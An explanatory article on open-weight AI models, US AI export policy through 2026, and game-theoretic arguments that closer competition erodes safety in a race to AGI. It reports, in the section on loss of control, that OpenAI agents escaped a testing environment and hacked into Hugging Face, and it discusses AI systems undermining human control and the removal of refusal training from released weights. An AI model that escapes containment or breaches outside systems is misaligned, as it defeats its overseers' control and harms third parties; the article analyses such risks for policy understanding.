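# Open-weight models, AI exports and the race to AGI

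## What are open-weight models and AI exports, and what is the worry about them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to an input, such as a question. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model and change it. AI exports are foreign sales of the products used to build and run AI systems, especially specialised chips, but also data-centre equipment, software and finished models. The United States government has promoted open-weight models and AI exports since it published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025.

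Critics worry that this policy gives more companies and states the means, and perhaps the motive, to compete for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people at nearly all intellectual work. They argue that a race with more competitors is more likely to end in catastrophe. Defenders reply that wide access spreads power and helps people protect themselves, and that holding back would achieve little while others supply the same things.

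### What a developer needs, and what each policy supplies

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms (the procedures by which a model learns) and compute (computing power). Developers also need skilled people to combine these inputs, and nearly all of this costs money.

Much of the compute goes into pre-training, in which a developer shows the model billions or trillions of examples until it has learned a broad range of knowledge. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Post-training, which adapts the resulting "base model" to particular uses, takes less compute but a great deal of labour. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That cost has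 grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and if that growth continues, the largest training runs will cost more than one billion dollars by 2027.

A weight release gives away the product of all this spending. The recipient can start from a finished model and adapt it, without paying for pre-training. The training data do not come with it, nor usually the code that the developer used for training, and of course no chips. At the top end the missing chips matter. Running and adapting the largest open models still takes substantial compute and expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out. (Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote that framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes models itself.)

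Selling chips is nearly the reverse of releasing open weights, because the buyer gets compute but nothing that any model has learned. The buyer must find data, algorithms and engineers elsewhere, or start from a published model. Chips and open weights therefore complement each other, and a buyer with both has less left to find than a buyer with only one.

A full-stack export is a package of American chips, data-centre equipment, models, software and standards. It can give a country a working AI industry faster than chips alone would, but how far it creates a new competitor depends on the terms. If the seller keeps the weights and the customer only sends requests to the model, the customer can use AI but gains little of what it needs to build it. A customer that controls the data centre can use the same chips to train its own models.

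### Degrees of access

AI models range from fully open to fully closed. The table lists the steps that Bengio and colleagues distinguish, and adds what the developer can still control at each.

| Degree of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted access, through an app or website | Use the model inside the developer's product | Monitor use, update filters, cut off users, shut the model down |
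| Access through an API, a channel by which other software sends requests to the model | Build the model into their own products | The same |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Also train the model further for their own needs | The same |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and copy the model | Publish a better version, which users may ignore |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer made the model | Try to enforce the licence |
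| Full open source | The same, for any purpose | Publish a better version |

The most important difference in the table is whether the weights are public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) identifies their release as the point at which a developer loses operational control. The rows below that point differ in how much outsiders can learn and what the licence permits. For example, without the training data and code, nobody can rebuild a model from scratch or fully check how it came to behave as it does.

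Many people use "open source" loosely, for any model they can download. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models, but with a restrictive licence and without the training code. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), find that the AI Action Plan also conflates open weights with open source. They argue for replacing the single scale of openness with separate ones for eight components of an AI system, from compute and data to the people who do the work. A government could then favour open weights and still restrict access to chips.

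### Why nobody can recall published weights

Weights are files that anyone who has downloaded them can store, copy and post elsewhere, so the developer can't reach every copy. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual users. It does little to stop a determined user who finds another copy. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe this as having "no undo button". A developer that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but it can't withdraw them after release.

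When a company finds a flaw in a hosted model, it can fix the model for every user at once, but people who have downloaded a model's weights must choose to install the fix. A model's safeguards also do not reliably survive release. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with the weights can train the refusals away. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model to a harmless task. Licences offer little protection against these problems. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

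So safety depends far more on testing before release than it does for a hosted model, and the tests are not good enough to rely on that heavily with confidence. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal a danger but cannot establish that a system is safe. National borders do not contain the risk either, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open weights as a shared international problem.

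A model's abilities can also spread when a company offers only hosted access. The company can cancel an account, but it cannot take back the answers it has already given, and a rival can train another model on those answers to acquire some of the first model's abilities, a practice called distillation. Thieves might also steal closed weights, and a stolen file is as hard to recall as a published one, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

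A seller may find it hard to retrieve a chip after delivery, but the buyer cannot copy it and must return to one of a few suppliers for more. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes earlier work that calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". This means governments can notice large stocks of it, keep it from particular buyers and count it, none of which they can do with a file on the internet.

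### AGI, loss of control and race dynamics

Definitions of AGI vary. Bengio and colleagues use the term for a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

Loss of control here means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It would require a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The tendency need not come from malice, because training can leave a system with goals that its developers did not intend. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, as CNN's *Open vs. closed* reported that August. Such an escape is not loss of control as long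 as people can still find and stop the agents. Experts disagree widely about whether anything worse is likely. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Deliberate misuse could cause such harm, for instance if someone used a model to help make a biological weapon.

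Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to sacrifice caution for speed because a rival may arrive first. Competition doesn't always create this pressure, since companies can compete on price, or even on safety, without skipping tests. The worry is about races in which being careful takes time, so the less careful developer gets ahead.

### The critics' argument

The critics' case, put in order, makes four claims:

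1. Weight releases and exports widen the set of actors able to build AI at or near the frontier, the highest level of capability that anyone has reached.
2. They change the incentive to compete, since more actors now see a chance of winning and the leaders feel less safe in front.
3. Closer competition makes developers less cautious.
4. Less caution, or simply more hands on capable systems, makes catastrophe likelier.

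The claim about able competitors rests on cost. A newcomer that would have needed hundreds of millions of dollars for pre-training can start with a model someone else has already trained. Bengio and colleagues say that distillation and methods for spreading training over many sites already let actors with fewer resources develop and deploy powerful systems.

The claim about incentives is that a state that once thought AGI was out of reach may decide to fund an attempt if it can buy the chips and download a model only months behind the best. A leader that sees this state catching up may then speed up too. National rivalry adds to the pressure, because the White House treats American dominance in AI as a matter of national security.

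Bengio and colleagues describe how a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Governments can face the same choice when they believe other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

The final claim describes two ways disaster could happen. In the first, a developer in a hurry deploys a system without finding its faults. In the second, developers are as careful as before, but so many people have capable models that someone eventually misuses or mishandles one. Someone who rejects everything the critics say about racing could still worry about the second.

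### The defenders' argument

Defenders of open weights worry about a different danger, that a few companies or governments will control the most powerful technology there is. Tse and colleagues say one benefit of open weights is that they spread the capacity to develop and govern AI beyond a small set of rich countries and laboratories. Defenders also argue that if everyone soon has what the leader has, being first is worth less, so developers have less reason to cut corners for a few months' lead.

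Access to the weights also lets independent researchers check a developer's claims against the model itself, and some work on how models function internally is impossible without them. Access can also help defenders. Hugging Face said that it had to use an open-weight Chinese model to diagnose and fight off the recent attack by OpenAI's agents, because guardrails in the closed models got in the way. Nvidia argues more generally that defenders need tools they can study and adapt, though it also sells chips to the people who would run those tools. According to CNN, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has said that he does not oppose open weights but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

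Finally, defenders of open release and exports argue that withholding the technology fails. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish capable models, so an American company that stops publishing may only send its users to them. Similarly, a country that cannot buy American chips and software will look for another supplier, and the United States will lose a customer and some influence. Defenders therefore want to judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that the total risk from a series of releases may become large even if each one adds an acceptably small amount.

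Tse and colleagues also say there is no substantial evidence that open release worsens loss-of-control risk relative to proprietary release. Critics can accept this and keep their argument, because the claim compares two ways of releasing a model, while they are concerned about how a release affects everyone else's pace.

The defenders' claims depend on one another less than the critics' do. Even if open weights helped attackers more than the people trying to stop them, withholding the weights could still be futile. The critics' argument about racing fails if any one of its steps is wrong, though their worry about so many people having access to the models would remain.

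### Which claims are about facts, and which about behaviour

Some of these claims are empirical, and it is clear what would count as evidence for them. Researchers can measure how much time a published model saves a competitor, what a given number of chips makes possible, how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards and how soon a comparable model appears elsewhere. The answers may be uncertain, and they change as models improve.

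Claims about incentives are harder to test, because nobody can observe how hard a company would have raced if its rival had published nothing. Both sides therefore rely on assumptions about how developers behave. They agree that openness shrinks the leader's advantage, but critics infer that followers will try harder because they can now win, while defenders infer that everyone will try less hard because there is less to win. Both effects could occur at once, and which is larger depends on what competitors think they stand to gain. A company seeking a few months of extra sales will respond to openness differently from a government that expects the first AGI to decide the balance of power.

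The claim that closer competition reduces caution is partly empirical and partly theoretical. Investigators can look for cases in which a company shortened its testing after a rival's launch, but applying the finding to AGI takes a theory, because nobody has raced to build AGI before. The claim that others would fill the gap if American companies stopped publishing open-weight models also goes beyond the evidence. Chinese open-weight models already exist, but whether their makers would publish as much without American competition is a prediction.

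*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) formally analyses whether a laboratory should restrict access to a model it already has, which could serve good or harmful ends. If it does, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each decide how much effort to put into finding a substitute. When the adversaries have stronger incentives, or are better at getting round restrictions, they can obtain substitutes faster than the defenders, so withholding delays the defenders more. But the analysis also includes opportunistic adversaries, who become more numerous as public access gets cheaper, and that counts against release. Which policy is better therefore depends partly on how hard each group would try to find a substitute, which has to be judged before either group has faced that choice.

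## What has the United States promoted, and what has changed since 2025?

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, and President Donald Trump signed an executive order on exporting American AI. These documents set the policy that the critics object to. The export programme is now running, with rules, applicants and a first list of approved sellers, while support for open-weight models has remained mostly encouragement. In 2026 officials argued more about whether to test open models and what to do about Chinese ones than about how to promote them.

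Some of these measures are on the public record. Others are known only from people who spoke to reporters without giving their names.

| Date | Measure | Basis for what is known | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Published text | Recommendations to federal agencies |
| July 2025 | Order on exporting American AI | Published text | Binds agencies; companies may apply |
| March 2026 | Framework for AI legislation | Published text | Recommendations to Congress |
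| June 2026 | Order on testing models before release | Published text | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers |
| August 2026 | Testing framework that exempts open-weight models | Unnamed people; no published text at the time | Voluntary |
| Mid-2026 onwards | Limits on Chinese open-weight models | Mostly unnamed people | No general limit by mid-November 2026 |
| November 2026 | First approved export packages | Official announcement | Government support, but no guaranteed licence or sale |

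### What the Action Plan recommends

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, gives domestic and foreign reasons for favouring open models. Start-ups can adapt open models without depending on a company that sells access to a closed one. Many businesses and government offices hold data too sensitive to send to an outside vendor. Academic researchers often need the weights, and sometimes the training data, for rigorous experiments. Internationally, open models could become standards in parts of business and research, so the White House wants the leading ones to be American and based on American values.

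The recommendations are milder than these reasons might suggest. The White House lets developers decide whether to publish weights and asks agencies only to create a "supportive environment". Only one of the five actions it lists directly concerns the use of open models. It asks a Commerce Department agency to bring companies and officials together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them. None of the five actions pays or requires developers to release models.

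Three of the others are about access to compute and other research resources. Companies that rent out compute on a large scale often demand long contracts, which most academics and many start-ups can't afford. The White House wants agencies to help build a market where buyers can pay for compute to use at once or agree a price now for later delivery, as they can with commodities. It also wants technology companies to open more of their compute, models and data to researchers through the National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation pilot. These measures would help people study or adapt published models, but they are unlikely to create a rival to the leading laboratories, which use far more compute.

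Under the plan, the Commerce Department should gather export proposals from groups of companies. Other agencies should then help arrange deals that meet American security requirements, according to the passage quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, a guide to the policy by the think tank IAPS.

The same plan calls for tighter export controls on chips and for government evaluations of the national-security risks of frontier models. The White House concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends research on how models work internally and how to control them, mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. But the White House treats the race as something to win (the plan's full title begins "Winning the Race") and pays little attention to the danger that racing itself might create.

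### What an export package must contain

The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) is the executive order behind the exports programme. It requires every package to cover five layers:

1. hardware, including chips, servers, data-centre storage, cloud services and networking
2. systems for supplying and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for those models
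5. applications for particular uses, such as education or healthcare

Groups of companies, which the order calls industry-led consortia, propose the packages. Each group must name the countries it wants to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, list the federal support it wants, and comply with export controls. The Secretary of Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments. A successful consortium gets priority access to federal support, which can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

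The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the programme, published the detailed rules in April 2026 in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A consortium offers a standing package, without needing to have found a buyer, and American officials then present it to foreign governments and companies as part of a "menu". The lead company must be American. The department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 percent of its value comes from the United States, and Americans must normally own at least 51 percent of the company that holds the rights to the model. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the model for a package sold in its own country.

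An easier rule for open-weight models lets a foreign company own the model, as long as a suitable American-owned company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. The rule excludes developers from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Commerce will therefore reject a package that contains a Chinese open-weight model, even if an American company runs the model on American chips. This published limit applies only to packages that the government endorses.

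The critics' argument depends largely on whether the buyer or the seller controls the data centre. Under the order and the call, sellers describe who will own and operate what, but neither document prescribes an arrangement. Commerce considers the security of each proposal case by case, including who the end users are. Two packages on the same menu could therefore differ greatly in how well they equip the buyer to compete.

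### How far the exports programme has got

Commerce announced the programme on 21 October 2025, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*. That was the last of the 90 days the order allowed. In November it gave companies more time to comment on the design. It accepted proposals from April to June 2026 and received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

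The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. In April it had said it aimed to decide on each proposal within 60 days of finding it complete, so even the last applicants might have expected an answer by late September. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*.

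By then the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, with SI short for "Super Intelligence". Its gateway for exporters is now the National SI Center (International Trade Administration, *National SI Center*, 2026). The programme uses the new label for the same kinds of product as before, although "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any person. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one consortium, in which the business-software company Salesforce offers AI agents that run on its own cloud system. A customer that only uses such agents gets little that would help it build AGI.

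The approved consortia get introductions to foreign governments, faster reviews of their export licences and referrals for federal finance, but no guarantee of a licence, loan or customer. By late November the programme had produced only a catalogue, and it's too early to say how much anyone will buy from it.

Commerce planned to open a second route on 30 November for companies that want help with a single deal, which need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This route could bring the programme closer to plain chip sales. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced one such sale, the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Qatar, in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

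Shortly before the November announcement, unnamed people told the *Wall Street Journal* that Commerce would soon name more than two dozen American "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* relayed the story. The benefits it describes closely match those of the exports programme, and it isn't clear whether the champions are a separate list.

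Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, not simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If the programme only approves such deals, it will bring the United States little benefit, but it will also add few able competitors. The rules in the April call partly meet this objection by favouring proposals for markets where American involvement could sway a buyer who might otherwise choose technology from a country of concern. Commerce can still approve a package for any market if it judges that to be in the national interest.

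### Testing before release, and the exemption for open weights

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law on AI. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes recommendations in seven areas, from child protection to overriding certain state laws (National Governors Association, *In Summary*). None is specifically about open weights, but one proposal would replace state laws that penalise a developer when someone else uses its model unlawfully (Bonner, Aqua and Tate, 2026, *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert*). Such laws are a greater threat to a company that has published its weights, because it can't cut off a user who breaks the law. The framework only recommends legislation, so it did not change anyone's liability.

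The administration turned to testing after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was adept at finding weaknesses in software. On 2 June Trump signed the order published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of a model's ability in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
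2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's reading, describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

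Under the order, a model becomes "covered" only because of its cyber abilities. Being able to help someone make a biological weapon, or tending to resist human control, would not qualify it.

Accounts differ on how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also reports that OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-5.6 after the administration asked it to. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

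The June order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. The testing framework introduced that distinction. Officials presented the framework to AI companies at a private meeting on 4 August but had not published it when the press described it, and the accounts differ. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that unnamed people told Bloomberg the government would not test Chinese open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026; roughly, "White House AI review excludes US open-weight models") is a Chinese state agency's summary of American press reports. According to the people it cites, the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. If that is right, the two accounts are compatible, because the framework would exclude every open-weight model. Outsiders cannot confirm this without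 the text.

The exemption looks backwards from a safety point of view, since testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. The practical arguments for it are that a voluntary American scheme had little chance of attracting Chinese developers, and that open-weight models may not yet have the abilities that worry the NSA. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, was well behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. But the second argument holds only while that gap lasts. Xinhua reports that officials might review open-weight models later if their abilities jump. Such a review would have to take place before the developer published the weights.

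National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said on the record that week that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American work on it. He also argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Others wanted more oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for compulsory safety reviews of both open and closed models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a large say, according to The Straits Times.

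Later in August the White House published a national security strategy for science and technology. It names AI as one of 15 critical areas and lists 12 subfields, but Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that its 24 pages never mention open weights or open-source software development. The omission suggests that open weights, despite the "geostrategic value" cited in 2025, were not yet a priority for national security planning. It does not show that the administration had changed its mind, because the strategy describes its lists as not comprehensive.

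### Proposals to limit Chinese models

The Action Plan encouraged American open models, but Chinese companies released many of the strongest open models in 2026. Officials soon accused those companies of cheating. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had illegally obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and had used distillation to copy abilities from American models. Bessent said Chinese companies could face sanctions if they had stolen intellectual property through distillation.

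The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all Chinese ones. A blanket ban would be simpler to apply, but it would deprive American companies of cheap, useful models that posed no security problem for them. Selective bans would avoid some of that loss, but officials would need to assess each model and keep up with new versions. Many technology companies signed a public letter opposing regulation of open weights.

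Either kind of ban would have a limited effect on global competition, because laboratories in other countries could still build on the published weights. A ban would mainly make American businesses less dependent on Chinese developers, and might reduce those developers' income and influence.

By mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations it names. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, a commentator's newsletter (Zhou, 2026), describes a more selective approach, including limits on government purchasing and support for American alternatives.

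By mid-November, officials were discussing a still milder idea. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that, according to three people who spoke to Reuters, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. The rule would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses a model from China's Alibaba for customer service. Airbnb replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the Chinese ones only through approved American providers. It was unclear whether the proposal had much support, and officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

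### Seeking dominance by spreading the technology

The administration wants the United States to dominate AI, yet it encourages companies to give away models and helps them sell the equipment to run and train other models. It acted on both aims on a single day in November, when the Commerce Department named its first exporters and issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports the rule, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains its terms.

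Officials do not see a contradiction between exporting AI and trying to lead in it. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary for international trade, said that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies." In the administration's view, the United States leads when other countries build on its technology and standards, and each country that does so is one less customer for China. Export controls are meant to keep the best chips from adversaries in the meantime.

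This reasoning works better for chips than for open weights, because the Chinese laboratories that the export controls target can download an American open-weight model like anyone else. For open weights, the administration has to hope that American models will become the standard, and that the resulting influence will outweigh the help the models give to rivals.

It also treats allies as customers, but the critics would count an ally as another competitor if American chips and models let it build AI near the frontier.

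## Why would closer competition make catastrophe more likely?

Critics think a newcomer at the frontier could make AI more dangerous even if it isn't reckless itself, because the developers ahead of it would have less time to spare and could become less careful. Bostrom (2016) made this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, before companies were publishing the weights of large language models. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code and research promptly. If all developers have the same algorithms, he reasoned, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front when very advanced AI becomes possible.

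Releasing a model's weights shares more than releasing its code, because the weights also contain what the developer's computing power and data produced. Chip exports make computing power more equal. The policies described above therefore reduce the differences that Bostrom expected to remain.

### Losing the time to be careful

Suppose, as Bostrom does, that a developer has a working AI system but needs six more months to design, install and test controls for it. If its lead is nine months, it can do this work and still launch three months before its nearest rival is ready. But if its lead is only four months, a rival that skips the work can launch two months before the leader finishes. The leader must then either launch a system it can't yet control or let a less careful developer go first.

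A short lead matters most if researchers cannot start the work early, for example because it depends on details of the finished system, and much less if they can do all of it in advance.

A careful rival would also need the six months, so it would not overtake the leader. But with many rivals, the leader has to worry about the least careful one. If ten rivals were close enough to overtake, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of skipping the work, the chance that at least one would skip it would be about 65 percent. Bostrom adds that a larger group would find it harder to agree to wait.

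A safe system may also be a weaker one. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept this until its researchers found a method of control that slowed the AI less, but a developer with a rival close behind would lose its lead.

Even people who want AGI soon can value being able to pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that considers only the interests of people already alive, concludes that the benefits often justify accepting a high risk of catastrophe. But it also finds that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly. A developer can do that only if no competitor is about to overtake it.

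Bostrom argues that openness today does little harm if AGI is still far off, because whatever developers publish now would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. A developer could publish now and stop later. But if everyone knows that it can stop, its openness doesn't credibly commit it to sharing the benefits of AGI, and that commitment is one of the main attractions of openness.

Competition encourages many precautions, because safety can help a developer win. A comment collected in *AI arms race*, a page on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system must be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world. Customers, for example, want a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so companies have a reason to work on those things. The critics' argument is about the precautions that take time or reduce performance and bring no commercial reward before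 the race is over. Testing for a rare failure that might appear only in a much more powerful system could be one of them.

### How a lead buys safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already put this trade-off into a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AGI. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of one.

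A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much worse a rival's success seems to it than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability over the second team *L*, and the enmity *e*. The second team can overtake by choosing a safety just below *s − L*. It would then win, and its payoff would be almost *s − L*, its own chance of avoiding disaster. If it stays behind, its payoff is *(1 − e)s*, the value it puts on the leader's success multiplied by the chance of that success. So it will overtake if

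*s − L > (1 − e)s*

which simplifies to

*s > L/e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *L/e*, its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without the algebra. Bova, Müller and Harack write out the payoffs and give the same formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.1. It would gain nothing by doing so, because the leader's victory is already worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to it. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises to 75 percent. The risk rises even though the teams' preferences haven't changed, because a leader with a smaller lead must cut safety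 further to stay ahead.

These percentages illustrate a pattern and are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure enmity or capability on such a scale. As long as the lead is smaller than the enmity, halving the lead halves the leader's safety. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader is completely safe and can lose the excess without becoming less safe. A weight release that helped followers catch up by a month could therefore do a lot of harm or none, depending on how far ahead the leader was.

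The lead needed for full safety depends on how long the safety work takes, so better safety techniques can make up for a shorter lead. In the model, the size of a lead is the time ahead divided by the time full safety takes. If full safety takes six months of work, a four-month lead is worth about 0.67, and with an enmity of 0.8, the leader would choose a safety level of about 0.83. If researchers found a way to do the same work in three months, the four-month lead would be enough for full safety.

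Lower enmity can also raise the leader's safety. With a lead of 0.2, cutting enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 brings the leader's safety back up to 0.5. Bova and colleagues show that sharing the winner's prize lowers the effective enmity in the model, because losing is then less bad. Bostrom similarly suggests that developers who expect to share in the benefits of AGI have less reason to put speed before safety. Openness could therefore have opposing effects on the leader's safety, reducing it by shortening the lead and raising it by lowering enmity.

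### Why fear of disaster may not be enough

Developers could take dangerous risks even though they do not want a catastrophe. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The teams in the model do not want a disaster either, but they take risks because each would rather run some risk of disaster and win than let a rival win.

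Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that making the catastrophe worse would not deter anyone once a race is under way. As a simplified example, suppose two countries can each deploy an AGI that has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each country would lose 300. If there is no catastrophe, the first to deploy gains 100 and the other gets nothing. On average, the first loses 100 (half of 100 minus half of 300), and the other loses 150. Both would be better off if neither deployed. But a country that expects its rival to deploy anyway does better by 50 if it goes first. That difference would be the same if a catastrophe meant losing 3,000, because the country faces the same risk of that loss whether it goes first or second.

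This depends on two assumptions: that the rival will deploy whatever the other country does, and that its system is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. If one country's restraint made the other more likely to wait, or if the rival were more careful, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which it does matter. Two players decide whether to race at all, and cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AGI (AGI with goals its makers did not intend) is greater than the advantage of going first. Fear of catastrophe may therefore do more to prevent a race than to stop one that has already started.

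### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random from between zero and some maximum. If the maximum is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions, and the risk is lower. The table applies their formulas to a maximum capability of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.8.

| What each team knows | Average risk of disaster, two teams | Average risk of disaster, five teams |
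|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 69% | 88% |
| Only its own capability | 81% | 90% |
| Everyone's capability | 79% | 90% |

More teams make disaster more likely in every row. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own. The average gap between the top two is the maximum capability divided by one more than the number of teams, so it falls from about 0.17 with two teams to about 0.08 with five.

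However, adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than skipping precautions does. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and with more teams in the race the winner is less likely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk, which is always lowest when no team knows how capable any team is. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether taking a risk would gain it anything. Public knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge when enmity is at its maximum, but it can be safer when enmity is lower, as it is in the table.

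This matters for open weights because anyone can test a published model and see how good its developer is. But companies already advertise what their closed models can do, so keeping weights private would not bring back the ignorance described in the first row. Bostrom also points out that knowing what AI can do helps governments and the public prepare for it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement between teams would need.

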